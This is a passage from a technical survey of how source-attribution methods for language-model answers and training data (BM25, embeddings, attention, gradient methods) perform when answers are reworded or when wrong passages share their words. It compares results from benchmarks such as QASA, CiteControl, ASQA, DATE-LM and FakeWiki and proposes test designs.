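Even a well-checked set gives only an estimate of the drop. A study of chatbot conversations is a useful model for reporting the uncertainty. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, trained a system to find which of a user's messages, and which words in them, contributed to an unsafe reply. They paraphrased the user's messages and scored the system again:

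| Score | Original | Paraphrased | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for messages | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 | −21.5 to −8.9 |
| F1 for spans within messages | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 | −6.7 to 0.0 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related conversations and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores. The drop for messages is clearly greater than zero, but the drop for spans is borderline.

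The same paraphrases thus affected one score much more than the other. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that choosing the right message is more sensitive to wording than finding the right words inside it.

Some of the 15-point drop may come from incorrect labels. The researchers created the labels by replacing parts of conversations with neutral text and testing whether the chatbot's reply became safer. They reused these labels for the paraphrased messages, but a reworded message may no longer influence the chatbot in the same way. Narrow confidence intervals don't correct for this kind of error. The comparison also covers only one system, so it can't show whether another method's score would have dropped less.

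### A procedure for QuoteSum

The following steps would repair the 2024 test.

1. **Clean the original spans.** Set aside spans such as "the" and any that more than one passage supports. Score them separately, since rewording can't make their labels unique.
2. **Sort the rest.** Separate the spans that contain a name or number from those that don't, and keep the two groups apart in all the results.
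3. **Choose the rewriters.** Use two language models from different developers, neither of them among the methods under test. Have people reword about 200 of the same spans to check for effects of machine style.
4. **Write several versions.** For each span, make a control that only reorders the words, a mild paraphrase and a strong one. For the strong one, give the model a list of the gold passage's content words to avoid, apart from names and numbers. Ask for four candidates each time. Produce one set of answers in which a single span changes and another in which the whole answer changes.
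5. **Measure the change.** Report the share of spans altered, the token-Jaccard overlap and the longest shared run of words, before and after. Decide in advance how far BM25 must fall on the strong version. Losing half its lead over guessing would take it from 76% to about 54%. If it falls less, rewrite all the spans more strongly instead of picking out those it gets wrong.
6. **Check the meaning in both directions.** Send every paraphrase that fails the automatic check to a person, who approves or corrects it. Flag the corrections and discard nothing because a model rejected it.
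7. **Check the gold source.** Have three people each review at least 300 randomly chosen spans against all the passages, without seeing the labels and with some planted mismatches. This is affordable, because QuoteSum has fewer than four passages per question. At 50 judgments an hour, the 900 judgments would take 18 hours. If the reviewers find more than a few faults, extend the review to the whole set.
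8. **Run every method on every version.** Include BM25, an exact-phrase matcher, current prompted language models and human readers. For the hidden-state method, report results both with the layer chosen on copied text and with a layer chosen again on reworded training answers.
9. **Report paired differences.** Average the versions of each span before comparing methods, so that three wordings don't count as three independent spans. Resample whole questions to get an interval for each method's drop and for the gap between any two drops. Give the results in points and in log-odds, for each strength of paraphrase and for spans with and without names.

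## How do methods compare on answers that share few words with their source?

Many benchmarks already contain both copied and reworded answers, so researchers can test methods for reliance on shared words without rewriting any answers. They measure the lexical overlap between each answer and its gold source, group the items by overlap, and compare the methods within each group. This avoids the risk of a paraphrasing model changing an answer's meaning, and it keeps the gold sources that people originally chose. However, the groups contain different questions, whereas a paraphrase test compares two versions of the same item.

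### Sorting QASA by overlap

Goo and colleagues report the fullest comparison. On QASA, their set of 1,375 questions about research papers, they compared BM25 with Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google that had the best overall score. The table gives recall@1 for questions grouped by the token-Jaccard overlap between the answer and its gold passage. The figures for the second-lowest quarter are calculated from those for the lowest half and the lowest quarter.

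| Overlap with gold passage | Questions | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest half | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0 |
| Lowest half | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 | 0.141 |
| Second-lowest quarter | 344 | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.052 |
| Lowest quarter | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 | 0.230 |
| All | 1,375 | 0.690 | 0.761 | 0.071 |

From the half of answers with the highest word overlap to the quarter with the lowest, BM25 loses 58.7 points and Gemma loses 35.7. Both start from the same score, so BM25's loss is also larger in log-odds.

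Gemma alone found the gold passage for 177 questions and BM25 alone for 80, a net advantage of 97 questions (McNemar z of about 6). The gaps in the table imply that roughly 79 of those 97 come from the quarter with the lowest word overlap, 18 from the next quarter, and none from the highest half. The two methods would have scored the same on a benchmark made up of questions like those in the highest half, although Gemma finds nearly 1.8 times as many sources as BM25 in the lowest quarter.

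Even answers in the lowest quarter for overlap share some words with their source, and BM25 finds the gold passage for them about nine times as often as random choice would. It also rarely misses by much. Over the whole set, BM25 placed 87.5% of the gold passages in its top five and Gemma placed 87.4%, so Gemma's advantage is in ranking the right passage first.

The result also doesn't apply to language models in general. Two Qwen3.6 models scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the full set, well below BM25. Goo and colleagues don't break down those scores by word overlap, so the Qwen models could still be better than BM25 on the reworded answers and much worse on the copied ones.

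### Are the low-overlap questions harder anyway?

Gemma's own loss of 36 points is hard to interpret. Gemma may rely partly on shared words, or the questions in the lowest quarter may be harder for any reader, since an answer that shares few words with its passage often draws a conclusion from it or condenses a long argument. Annotators may also have disagreed more about which passage supports such an answer.

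Token-Jaccard overlap makes this worse, because even a verbatim copy scores low if it is short and the passage is long. QASA's lowest quarter therefore probably includes some short copied answers, which give any method little text to use, alongside the reworded ones. Sorting by the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage would avoid this, since a verbatim copy would always score 1.

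BM25's loss is less informative than Gemma's because BM25 works by matching shared words, and the lowest group contains the questions with the fewest. The gap between the two methods is better evidence than either loss alone, since both were tested on the same questions. But the gap could also widen if the low-overlap questions are harder for other reasons, such as requiring more careful reading. A good language model would then outperform BM25 on them even if the wording made no difference.

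To help separate these explanations, researchers could keep the same questions and reword the answers in the highest-overlap half until their overlap matched that of the lowest quarter. If Gemma still scored near 0.886 on the reworded answers, missing words would not explain its score of 0.529 on the lowest quarter. Human accuracy in each group would also show how much harder the low-overlap questions are.

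### Missing words and extra reasoning

CiteControl, Buchmann and Gurevych's citation benchmark, varies overlap and reasoning separately. The relation between an answer and a document is explicit if the document contains the answer verbatim, and implicit if the document is needed but doesn't contain the answer. The reasoning may use a single document, chain facts from several documents, or combine facts into a new one, such as the time between two events.

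Each question comes with about 20 documents. The scores below are the percentage of gold documents that a method found. A method could return one more document than the number of gold documents, so it could return two on RepliQA and BoolQ-M, where each question has one gold document. The language models' scores cover only the questions they answered correctly, while the retrievers received the correct answer with every question.

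| | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the answer | explicit | implicit | explicit for the last document in the chain | mixed |
| Reasoning | one document | one document | chain of 2 to 4 facts | chain of 2 facts, or a time span |
| BM25 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 70.8 |
| Dragon (embedding retriever) | 99.4 | 100 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted to cite | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
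| GPT-5.2, prompted to cite | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, average attention | 99.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 | 41.4 |

RepliQA and BoolQ-M questions each need only one document, but the share of the answer's words that occur in that document is 100% for RepliQA and 3% for BoolQ-M. BM25 scores 30 points lower on BoolQ-M, while Dragon and the two prompted models score no lower. Every method, including GPT-5.2, scores lower on questions that need several documents. Low word overlap alone therefore seems to do little harm to a capable model, which makes it more plausible that Gemma's drop on QASA comes largely from harder reasoning.

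BoolQ-M is a lenient test, however, because the methods can also use its yes-or-no questions. On average, 72% of a question's words occur in the gold paragraph, compared with 27% in the others. The distractors are random paragraphs from other questions, so a method can usually find the gold paragraph by recognising the topic. In RepliQA, most distractors come from the same document as the gold paragraph. The two benchmarks therefore differ in their distractors as well as in word overlap, and this favours methods that are good at recognising topics when the benchmarks are compared.

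The last row of the table is relevant to the hidden-state method because both methods rely on a model's internal states. Language models compute attention in many parallel units called heads. Buchmann and Gurevych averaged the attention from the answer to each document over all the heads. With Qwen3-32B, this method found almost every source of a copied answer but only 15% of the sources in BoolQ-M, barely above the 10% that two random picks would find.

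Low word overlap is only one possible reason for a poor score, because a one-word answer also provides very little attention to average. Scores vary with the model and the weighting too. Averaging Llama-3.1-8B's attention identified 89.6% of the sources in BoolQ-M, and Qwen3-32B reached 79.6% when the researchers learned a weight for each head from training data. So a method may score poorly on reworded answers because it reads the model's internal states badly, even if those states contain the information needed to identify the source.

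Shared words can also cause a model to miss a source. Some NeoQA questions need two articles, one of which contains the answer verbatim. Others ask for a time span that appears in neither article. Most models found more of the gold articles for the time-span questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an explicit match biases models towards citing only the article that contains it.

### Labelling the kind of rewording

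*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) labels how each sentence relates to each of its sources, which distinguishes a paraphrase from an inference in a way that counting shared words doesn't. The labels are quotation (a full or partial copy), compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference (a logical conclusion) and "other" (which includes cases such as negation). The dataset has 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences, taken from summaries and answers in existing datasets.

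The results by label measure only how well GPT-4o named the relation. Zhu and colleagues tested the model with the full documents and with a short list of retrieved sentences. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are the share of pairs in each class that GPT-4o labelled correctly.

| Correct label | Full documents | Retrieved sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 71.6% of 1,579 | 61.7% of 1,690 |
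| Compression | 63.0% of 2,584 | 61.6% of 2,597 |
| Inference | 25.9% of 649 | 44.5% of 672 |
| Other | 5.3% of 19 | 25.0% of 28 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that quotation is the easiest class and inference the hardest. With retrieved sentences, though, quotation and compression are equally easy. GPT-4o mislabelled 311 of the 672 inferences as compressions, slightly more than it labelled correctly.

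The paper doesn't break down the tracing scores by label, so we can't tell whether inferred sentences are harder to trace to their sources. This breakdown would be a useful addition to the QASA analysis, but the way the team chose the gold sources would complicate it. Three retrievers each returned ten candidate sentences, and GPT-4o received only the candidates that at least two of them had returned. Two of the three, BM25 and a program that looks for common subsequences, match words, so every candidate GPT-4o received had been returned by at least one word matcher.

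Human annotators then looked for missing sources, but they could easily overlook a thoroughly reworded one in a long document. This may be one reason BM25's ten sentences contained 79% of the gold sources on average, compared with 70% for the embedding retriever.

It is also unclear which label paraphrases received. GPT-4o first chose from ten finer labels, which the researchers merged into the final four. Zhu and colleagues define quotation as copying and put paraphrase under compression, but in an appendix to the preprint they list "paraphrase" and "reordering" under quotation. Anyone using the labels to compare copied with reworded text would have to check how paraphrases were labeled. The annotators' agreement on the labels was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 to 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

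### Questions without a literal match

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, hides one line, called the needle, in a long stretch of book text and pairs it with a question written to share almost no words with it. In one needle, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Answering it requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

The benchmark tested 12 models that were said to handle at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

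Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives these percentage accuracies for two Qwen models. QA-1 is a more conventional question-answering task.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 |
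| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 75.4 |

The two tasks differ in more than shared words because NoLiMa also requires outside knowledge. But not knowing about brandade can't explain all the failures. When the researchers used the question to adjust how Qwen2.5-7B encodes token positions, its NoLiMa score rose to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. The adjustment adds no knowledge about food, so the model must often have failed to find or use the right line before the adjustment.

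A model's internal states can help find the evidence for an answer, even without training for the task. *UNREAL* (2026) splits the NoLiMa text into chunks and compares each chunk with the question, using averages of the vectors from which the model Nemotron-3-Nano computes attention. This method finds the evidence more often than random choice does. In the same paper, distractors chosen by a retriever lowered NoLiMa scores more than random distractors did.

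The original benchmark scores only the answer. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) also require the model to cite the line that supports its answer, in texts of up to a million characters. In one version, a second line states the linking fact, which in the example would be that brandade contains fish. In experiments that included models as recent as GPT-5.5, they found that models cited incomplete evidence when there were two needles, which scoring the answers alone would miss.

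NoLiMa's question avoids the needle's words, but the answer, "Stuart", is in the needle. An attribution system receives the answer, so BM25 can find the needle by that name if it appears nowhere else in the book. To test source attribution without this word match, NoLiMa would need an answer that also avoids the needle's words, such as "One of the characters has to refuse the brandade."

### How much do real answers copy?

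How much the QASA gaps matter depends on how often a system's answers resemble each group. If 90% of its answers were like those in the highest half and 5% like those in each of the lower quarters, Gemma would lead BM25 by 1.4 points. If 20% were like the highest half, 20% like the second-lowest quarter and 60% like the lowest, Gemma would lead by 14.8 points. Both mixtures are invented, and the gaps matter more if answers in practice are closer to the second.

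Several datasets suggest that copying is common. About three quarters of the tokens in VERI-GRAN's search-engine answers were copies, although that dataset includes only statements supported by a single sentence. In QASPER, another set of questions about research papers, Buchmann and Gurevych found that on average 85% of the words in extractive answers occurred in the evidence. For abstractive answers, which people wrote in their own words, the average was still 63%, compared with 17% for paragraphs that weren't evidence, so word matching could still help find the evidence. In TROVE, about a third of the pairs in GPT-4o's results with retrieved sentences were quotations, half were compressions and 13% were inferences.

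Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems that range from copying to free writing. They built five of these themselves:

- The extractive system returns a list of passages, like a search engine.
- The quoted system joins word-for-word quotations with a few words of its own.
- The paraphrased system rewords the quotations without adding or removing information.
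- The entailed system may also leave things out and draw conclusions.
- The abstractive system may add claims that have no source.

The other two were Google Gemini and a version of GPT-4 that answered without sources and had citations added afterwards.

Quotations made up 82% of the words in the quoted system's answers, which are the type that QuoteSum contains. To produce them, the researchers told GPT-4 to quote, generated each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. They don't report word overlap for the freer systems. They suspect that most commercial search engines that write answers are of the entailed or abstractive type.

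That is consistent with the high share of copied tokens in VERI-GRAN, because an entailed answer can reuse many of its source's words. One example asks whether two films had directors from the same country. The entailed answer draws a conclusion that no single source states, but it keeps the names of both films and both directors, so BM25 would find the right sources.

In another example, the user wants the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church explained to a third-grader. The entailed answer compares the church to "a big team that makes decisions together", while its source refers to an "emphasis on shared authority". The only content words the two sentences share are "Episcopal" and "Church", which also appear in another quotation. So the same system can produce answers that are easy or nearly impossible for a word matcher to attribute, depending on the request.

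Readers also need more help with reworded answers. They can find a copied phrase with a text search but may have to read the whole document to check a reworded sentence. Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence against its citations than a quoted one, and about three times as long for the GPT-4 answers with added citations. Some of the extra time came from having more citations to read, 3.14 per cited sentence compared with 1.19. These timings suggest that Gemma's advantage over BM25 is concentrated where it is most needed, although Goo and colleagues describe it as "concentrated where it is least needed".

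Unlike benchmark items, freely written answers also contain many sentences that their citations don't fully support. Citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences in the GPT-4 answers and 15.0% of those in the answers from the 2024 version of Gemini. QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN have a gold source for every marked span, so they can't test whether a method correctly returns nothing when a span has no source.

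A verbatim benchmark is therefore fairly representative of systems that quote their sources. Worledge and colleagues recommend quoting systems for high-stakes work, such as helping lawyers find and read legal documents. The benchmark is unrepresentative of chatbots that simplify, summarise or draw conclusions. Worledge and colleagues' annotators rated these freer answers as more useful, which gives developers a reason to build such chatbots. These studies don't measure how much current chatbots copy, and the amount probably varies with the task. Someone choosing an attribution method could measure the word overlap with sources in a few hundred of their own system's answers, then weight each method's score in each overlap group by that group's share of the answers.

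## What happens when a wrong source shares the words?

A paraphrase test removes the words that the right source shares with the answer but adds none to a wrong source, so it only partly tests for word matching. A full test also needs a hard distractor, which is a wrong passage that researchers write or choose because it shares many words with the answer. After a thorough paraphrase, a method that relies on word matching can only guess, whereas a hard distractor steers it towards the wrong passage.

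### The two-by-two design

Take the span "a storm flooded the lamp room" and a pool of two passages, one right and one wrong. Each comes in two versions, all with eight content words:

- Right, same words: "The keeper left Skerry in 1931 after a storm flooded the lamp room."
- Right, reworded: "The keeper left Skerry in 1931 after a gale swamped the lantern chamber."
- Wrong, ordinary: "The Skerry lighthouse opened in 1874 and burned whale oil until 1902."
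- Wrong, hard distractor: "The lamp room stayed dry in 1931 when a storm flooded the harbour."

| Right source | Wrong source | BM25, right | BM25, wrong | Word matching picks | Reading for meaning picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same words | ordinary | 1.26 | 0 | the right source | the right source |
| same words | hard distractor | 0.33 | 0.33 | either (tie) | the right source |
| reworded | ordinary | 0 | 0 | either (tie) | the right source |
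| reworded | hard distractor | 0 | 1.26 | the wrong source | the right source |

Over many such items, a pure word matcher would score 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% on the four rows, in order. A paraphrase test compares the first row with the third. It doesn't cover the last row, where the words match one passage and the meaning matches another, unless the rewording happens to introduce a word from a wrong passage.

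Most methods probably use both word overlap and meaning. Suppose a method adds a word score with weight w to a meaning score with weight 1 − w. In the first three rows, the words either favour the right source or are tied, so even a tiny weight on meaning gets every item right. In the last row, the two scores conflict. Suppose the meaning scores are 0.8 for the right source and 0.5 for the distractor, and the word scores are 0 and 0.5. The method is then right only if 0.3 × (1 − w) is greater than 0.5 × w, which means w must be below 0.375. A method could therefore pass a flawless paraphrase test while relying mostly on words.

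The last two rows also help with faulty paraphrases, because both use the same reworded source. If the rewording has damaged the meaning, accuracy falls in both rows, so any further loss in the last row has to come from the distractor. People should still be tested on both versions, because a passage that almost supports the answer is harder for people as well as models to reject.

Hard distractors also work around the names that GPT-4 left in the QuoteSum answers. BM25 can trace "the warden departed from Skerry in 1931" by the name and date alone. Researchers can add the same name and date to another passage instead of rewording them. If the pool also contained "Skerry gained a telephone line, a school and a post office in 1931", BM25 would score that passage and Passage 2 equally.

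The idea comes from two datasets for other tasks. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models can tell if one sentence implies another. In its dataset, HANS, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, as in "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". Four models that did well on an ordinary test almost always answered yes. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the pairs where yes was correct and mostly below 10% on the others. Models that merely found the sentences confusing would have scored closer to 50% on those pairs, the rate expected from guessing.

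*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The language model BERT scored over 90% on ordinary pairs of questions but 33% on the PAWS pairs. Training on some of the PAWS pairs raised its score on them to 85%, but a model that ignored word order could not learn the task.

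### Hard distractors on ASQA

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) reports a similar test on ASQA, a set of factual questions with long written answers. The test used 1,309 answer sentences from 339 examples. The pool for each sentence held the example's own passages (at least three) and five distractors, which were the passages from other examples with the highest word overlap. A method was correct if its top passage came from the sentence's own example, so a random guess would be right at least 3/8 of the time.

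| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Picked a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (token-Jaccard) | 0.775 | 22.5% |
| Embeddings | 0.934 | 6.6% |
| Both combined | 0.919 | 8.1% |
| Entailment model | 0.585 | 41.5% |

Word overlap was wrong more than three times as often as embeddings, and adding it to the embedding score made the result slightly worse. The combined score gave word overlap a weight of about 0.47. Accuracy stayed level at low weights and declined at higher ones. One would expect this pattern if shared words conflict with meaning on some items.

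The entailment model's 0.585 comes from a smaller sample of about 760 sentences in each of three runs. Word overlap scored 0.786 and embeddings 0.938 on that same sample, so the sample doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute the low score to a mismatch between the model and the task. An ASQA sentence often combines facts from several passages, and then no single passage implies it, which leaves the entailment model without a good choice. They say the score is not a judgment of entailment models in general.

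The labels are a more serious limitation. The researchers call them a "provenance proxy" because they record which example a passage came from, not whether it supports the sentence. If the lighthouse question were in ASQA, attributing "a storm flooded the lamp room" to Passage 1 would count as correct. A method only has to recognise the topic, which embeddings do well.

A comparison on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, suggests that telling a query's own passages from high-overlap distractors is much easier than finding the supporting passage. When methods ranked only a query's own passages and had to find the one a person had selected, word overlap scored 0.683 and embeddings 0.646. A second test added "hard" distractors (high-overlap passages from other queries) and accepted any of the query's own passages. Word overlap rose to 0.885, and embeddings, which had been slightly behind,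 rose to 0.995.

The researchers also warn against circular labels. In two small checks on ASQA, they set the "gold" labels by applying thresholds to the same word and embedding scores they were testing. On 20 examples, the combined score found the "gold" passage 96.6% of the time, and on ten pairs of answers its preference always agreed with a word-overlap measure. Because of the circularity, they count these results only as checks of internal consistency. If shared words decide which passage is labeled correct, a method that counts shared words will do well even if the labels are wrong. VERI-GRAN's character-matched spans have a milder form of this problem.

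Entailment models do much better when the wrong evidence is on the same topic as the claim. The same audit used VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset of short, edited claims that people had labelled as supported or not. It measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5. Three entailment-based models reached 0.81 to 0.89, while word overlap and embeddings stayed near 0.6. This reverses the ASQA result, likely because topic doesn't separate supported from unsupported claims in VitaminC and the decision depends on a detail. The researchers caution that this is one dataset from a different domain.

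Embeddings can also do far worse than one would expect from 0.934. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) paired each of 250 questions with two documents. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document stated the publisher in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. The other repeated the game's name several times but never mentioned the publisher. Embedding retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

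This is close to the last row of the two-by-two design, but the wrong document had other advantages. It was shorter and put the name at the start, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers prefer both independently. The query was also a question that didn't contain the publisher's name, whereas an attribution system would have the answer, "Ubisoft", and that word alone would favour the right document.

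### Swapping entities in training data

Tracing an answer to a model's training data raises the same problem. Shared wording probably helped BM25 win on FTRACE, the 2022 benchmark from Akyürek and colleagues. In *DATE-LM* (2025), Jiao, Pan and colleagues tried to remove that overlap by replacing entities in the training examples.

They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Microsoft and Google, and consistently replaced one with the other in half of the relevant examples. In one training example, the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada instead of Italy. After training, a model might also complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The task is to find the training examples that caused this error. The gold sources are therefore statements about other subjects with the same swap, and none of them has to mention Pietro Ferrero.

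The table compares this test with the team's own run of FTRACE, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. MRR is mean reciprocal rank, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Representation similarity compares hidden states, and the last five methods use gradients.

| Method | FTRACE, recall@50 | FTRACE, MRR | Swapped entities, recall@50 | Swapped entities, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.858 | 0.797 | 0.236 | 0.683 |
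| Representation similarity | 0.450 | 0.547 | 0.552 | 0.758 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.465 | 0.786 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.129 | 0.265 | 0.584 | 0.839 |
| LESS | 0.165 | 0.317 | 0.573 | 0.807 |
| DataInf | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.475 | 0.785 |
| EK-FAC | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.485 | 0.881 |

BM25 went from first to last in both recall@50 and MRR. With the other two models, it ranked last or second to last in recall@50 but fourth in MRR.

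Jiao and colleagues attribute the new ranking to the broken overlap, but part of BM25's fall in recall comes from the larger number of gold sources. Their version of FTRACE has 10 for each query. The new test has 2,473 training examples about the 20 entities, and half of them are altered, which gives about 62 gold sources for each entity if the groups are equal in size. A top 50 could then include at most 81% of them. BM25's recall of 0.236 means it found about 15 gold sources in its top 50, compared with 8.6 on FTRACE.

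MRR is less sensitive to this, and BM25's average over the three models barely moved, from 0.776 to 0.760. Having more gold sources makes a high first rank easier to get, so each one was probably harder to retrieve with BM25. But the ranking of methods changed mainly because the others improved. Gradient cosine similarity's average MRR rose from 0.36 to 0.88. The same thing happened when Akyürek's team introduced invented facts, and the result is ambiguous in the same way. Swapping an entity changes the wording, but it also makes the fact new to the model, which gives gradient methods something to detect.

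The team also ran a check that doesn't depend on gold labels. They removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the false answer. The largest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, still gave it 1% of the time after they removed the examples chosen by gradient cosine similarity, and 27% of the time after they removed those chosen by BM25. The plain gradient dot product did worse than BM25, at 33%, so using the model's gradients doesn't guarantee a better result.

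### One change at a time

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks like these disagree about BM25 because they differ in several ways at once. Its benchmark, CATT, changes one property of the training data at a time. In one task, a Qwen model learns invented functions that always return the same value. The queries use a form, such as "The output of f2(67) is", that never occurs in the documents that teach the functions. The hard distractors are extra training documents in exactly that form, but about an irrelevant function.

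Adding the distractors reduced the recall of TRAK, a gradient method, to almost zero. Without them, it had found about 90% of the sources when each function had one document. EK-FAC also lost recall. BM25 remained strong because the function's name is rare and the distractors don't contain it.

A passage can share most of a query's words without being a hard distractor for BM25, which gives little weight to common words. A test meant to mislead BM25 has to put the query's rare words in the wrong passage. More surprisingly, the shared format misled methods with access to the model's gradients but did not mislead BM25.

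Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods use gradients. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), and the two gradients are related by a simple factor:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the score. The score then depends mostly on the rest of the document, where the model is less certain. In a test with distractors and 50 documents per function, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Switching to log-odds raised recall to 0.35. Also keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 1.00, so the model's gradients already contained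 the necessary information.

### FakeWiki

FakeWiki has both reworded sources and hard distractors. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had three language models write encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and kept 3,537 after removing near-duplicates and titles that seemed to be real. Each article has five questions with short answers and three kinds of variant:

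- A paraphrase states the same facts in different words and counts as a correct source.
- A "retro-generated" article is about an unrelated topic, with the answers hidden in places such as footnotes. It also counts as correct.
- An "anti-document" keeps the article's topic and most of its wording, but a model has deleted or changed the facts that answer the questions. It never counts as correct.

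The researchers trained nine open-weight models on this text. They asked the models each question plainly and in four altered forms: inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, with many words replaced, and indirectly. Each attribution method then ranked the documents, and it succeeded if any correct version was in its top ten.

They tested eleven baselines. MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two texts share. The embedding retrievers SBERT, BGE and Contriever searched with either the model's answer alone or the question and answer together. The last baseline is an embedding model tuned on FakeWiki. The researchers also tested two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines SBERT with a comparison of the model's internal states, and ScoringModel is a ranker trained on responses to 80% of the articles and tested on the rest. The figures below are recall@10 in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B,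 one of the nine models.

| Method | Plain | Role-play | Irrelevant text | Words replaced | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MinHash, question and answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tuned embedding model | 29.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| SBERT-MiniLM, answer | 7.3 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 59.2 | 4.5 |
| SBERT-MPNet, answer | 7.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 55.7 | 4.7 |
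| SBERT-MiniLM, question and answer | 70.9 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| SBERT-MPNet, question and answer | 66.5 | 43.7 | 19.6 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| BGE, answer | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 34.0 | 2.3 |
| BGE, question and answer | 39.0 | 30.6 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Contriever, answer | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 25.7 | 1.4 |
| Contriever, question and answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| SteerFuse | 70.9 | 42.8 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 10.5 |
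| ScoringModel | 77.2 | 61.0 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 16.9 |

Averaged over all nine models, with the best baseline chosen separately for each model and condition, the results were:

| Method | Plain | Role-play | Irrelevant text | Words replaced | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 55.7 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 12.0 |
| SteerFuse | 69.2 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 14.5 |
| ScoringModel | 77.2 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 44.4 | 17.7 |

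MinHash's near-zero scores don't show that word matching fails on FakeWiki. If all five words of an answer occur in an article with 300 distinct words, the overlap is only 5/300, or 0.017, which MinHash can hardly distinguish from zero. BM25 works much better with short queries, but it isn't among the baselines.

The averages probably overstate the lead of the new methods. On plain questions, SBERT-MiniLM with the question and answer scores 61 to 77 for five of the models but only 29 to 41 for the other four, while BGE scores 33 to 44 for all nine. SteerFuse, which uses SBERT-MiniLM as a component, beats it by at most 1.2 points for the first five models but by 29 to 37 points for the other four, even though Li and colleagues credit SBERT with about 96% of the combination's gain. The simplest explanation is that the SBERT baselines for those four models ran with worse settings. For the first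 five models, ScoringModel's average lead over the best baseline on plain questions is about 8 points, compared with 21.5 for all nine.

Recall@10 is a weak test of the benchmark's main claim, that it separates real support from mere resemblance, because a method that ranks the anti-document first still succeeds if the original comes second. On the stricter recall@1, ScoringModel has no average lead over the best baseline on plain questions for the same five models, though it remains ahead on all five for role-play and irrelevant text. It seems to do better there because it handles disrupted questions better. Li and colleagues don't report how often anti-documents outrank the correct versions, which would most directly show whether shared words cause ranking errors.

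FakeWiki contains the documents needed for a two-by-two test. The original article shares wording with its anti-document, while the retro-generated version shares little with either. Researchers could rank one correct version, original or retro-generated, against one wrong document, either the anti-document or an unrelated article. The benchmark currently ranks all the versions in one pool and accepts any correct one, which combines the four cases into a single score.

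### Are edited and invented documents a fair test?

One could object that none of this text is natural, so a method may fail or succeed on it for reasons that wouldn't matter in practice.

Hard distractors do occur naturally. Goo and colleagues point out that a passage contradicting a claim uses the same vocabulary as one supporting it, so a word matcher cannot distinguish them. The ASQA distractors were also real, unedited passages, and word overlap picked the wrong passage for more than a fifth of the sentences. The objection applies more strongly to the particular ways researchers have edited or invented text.

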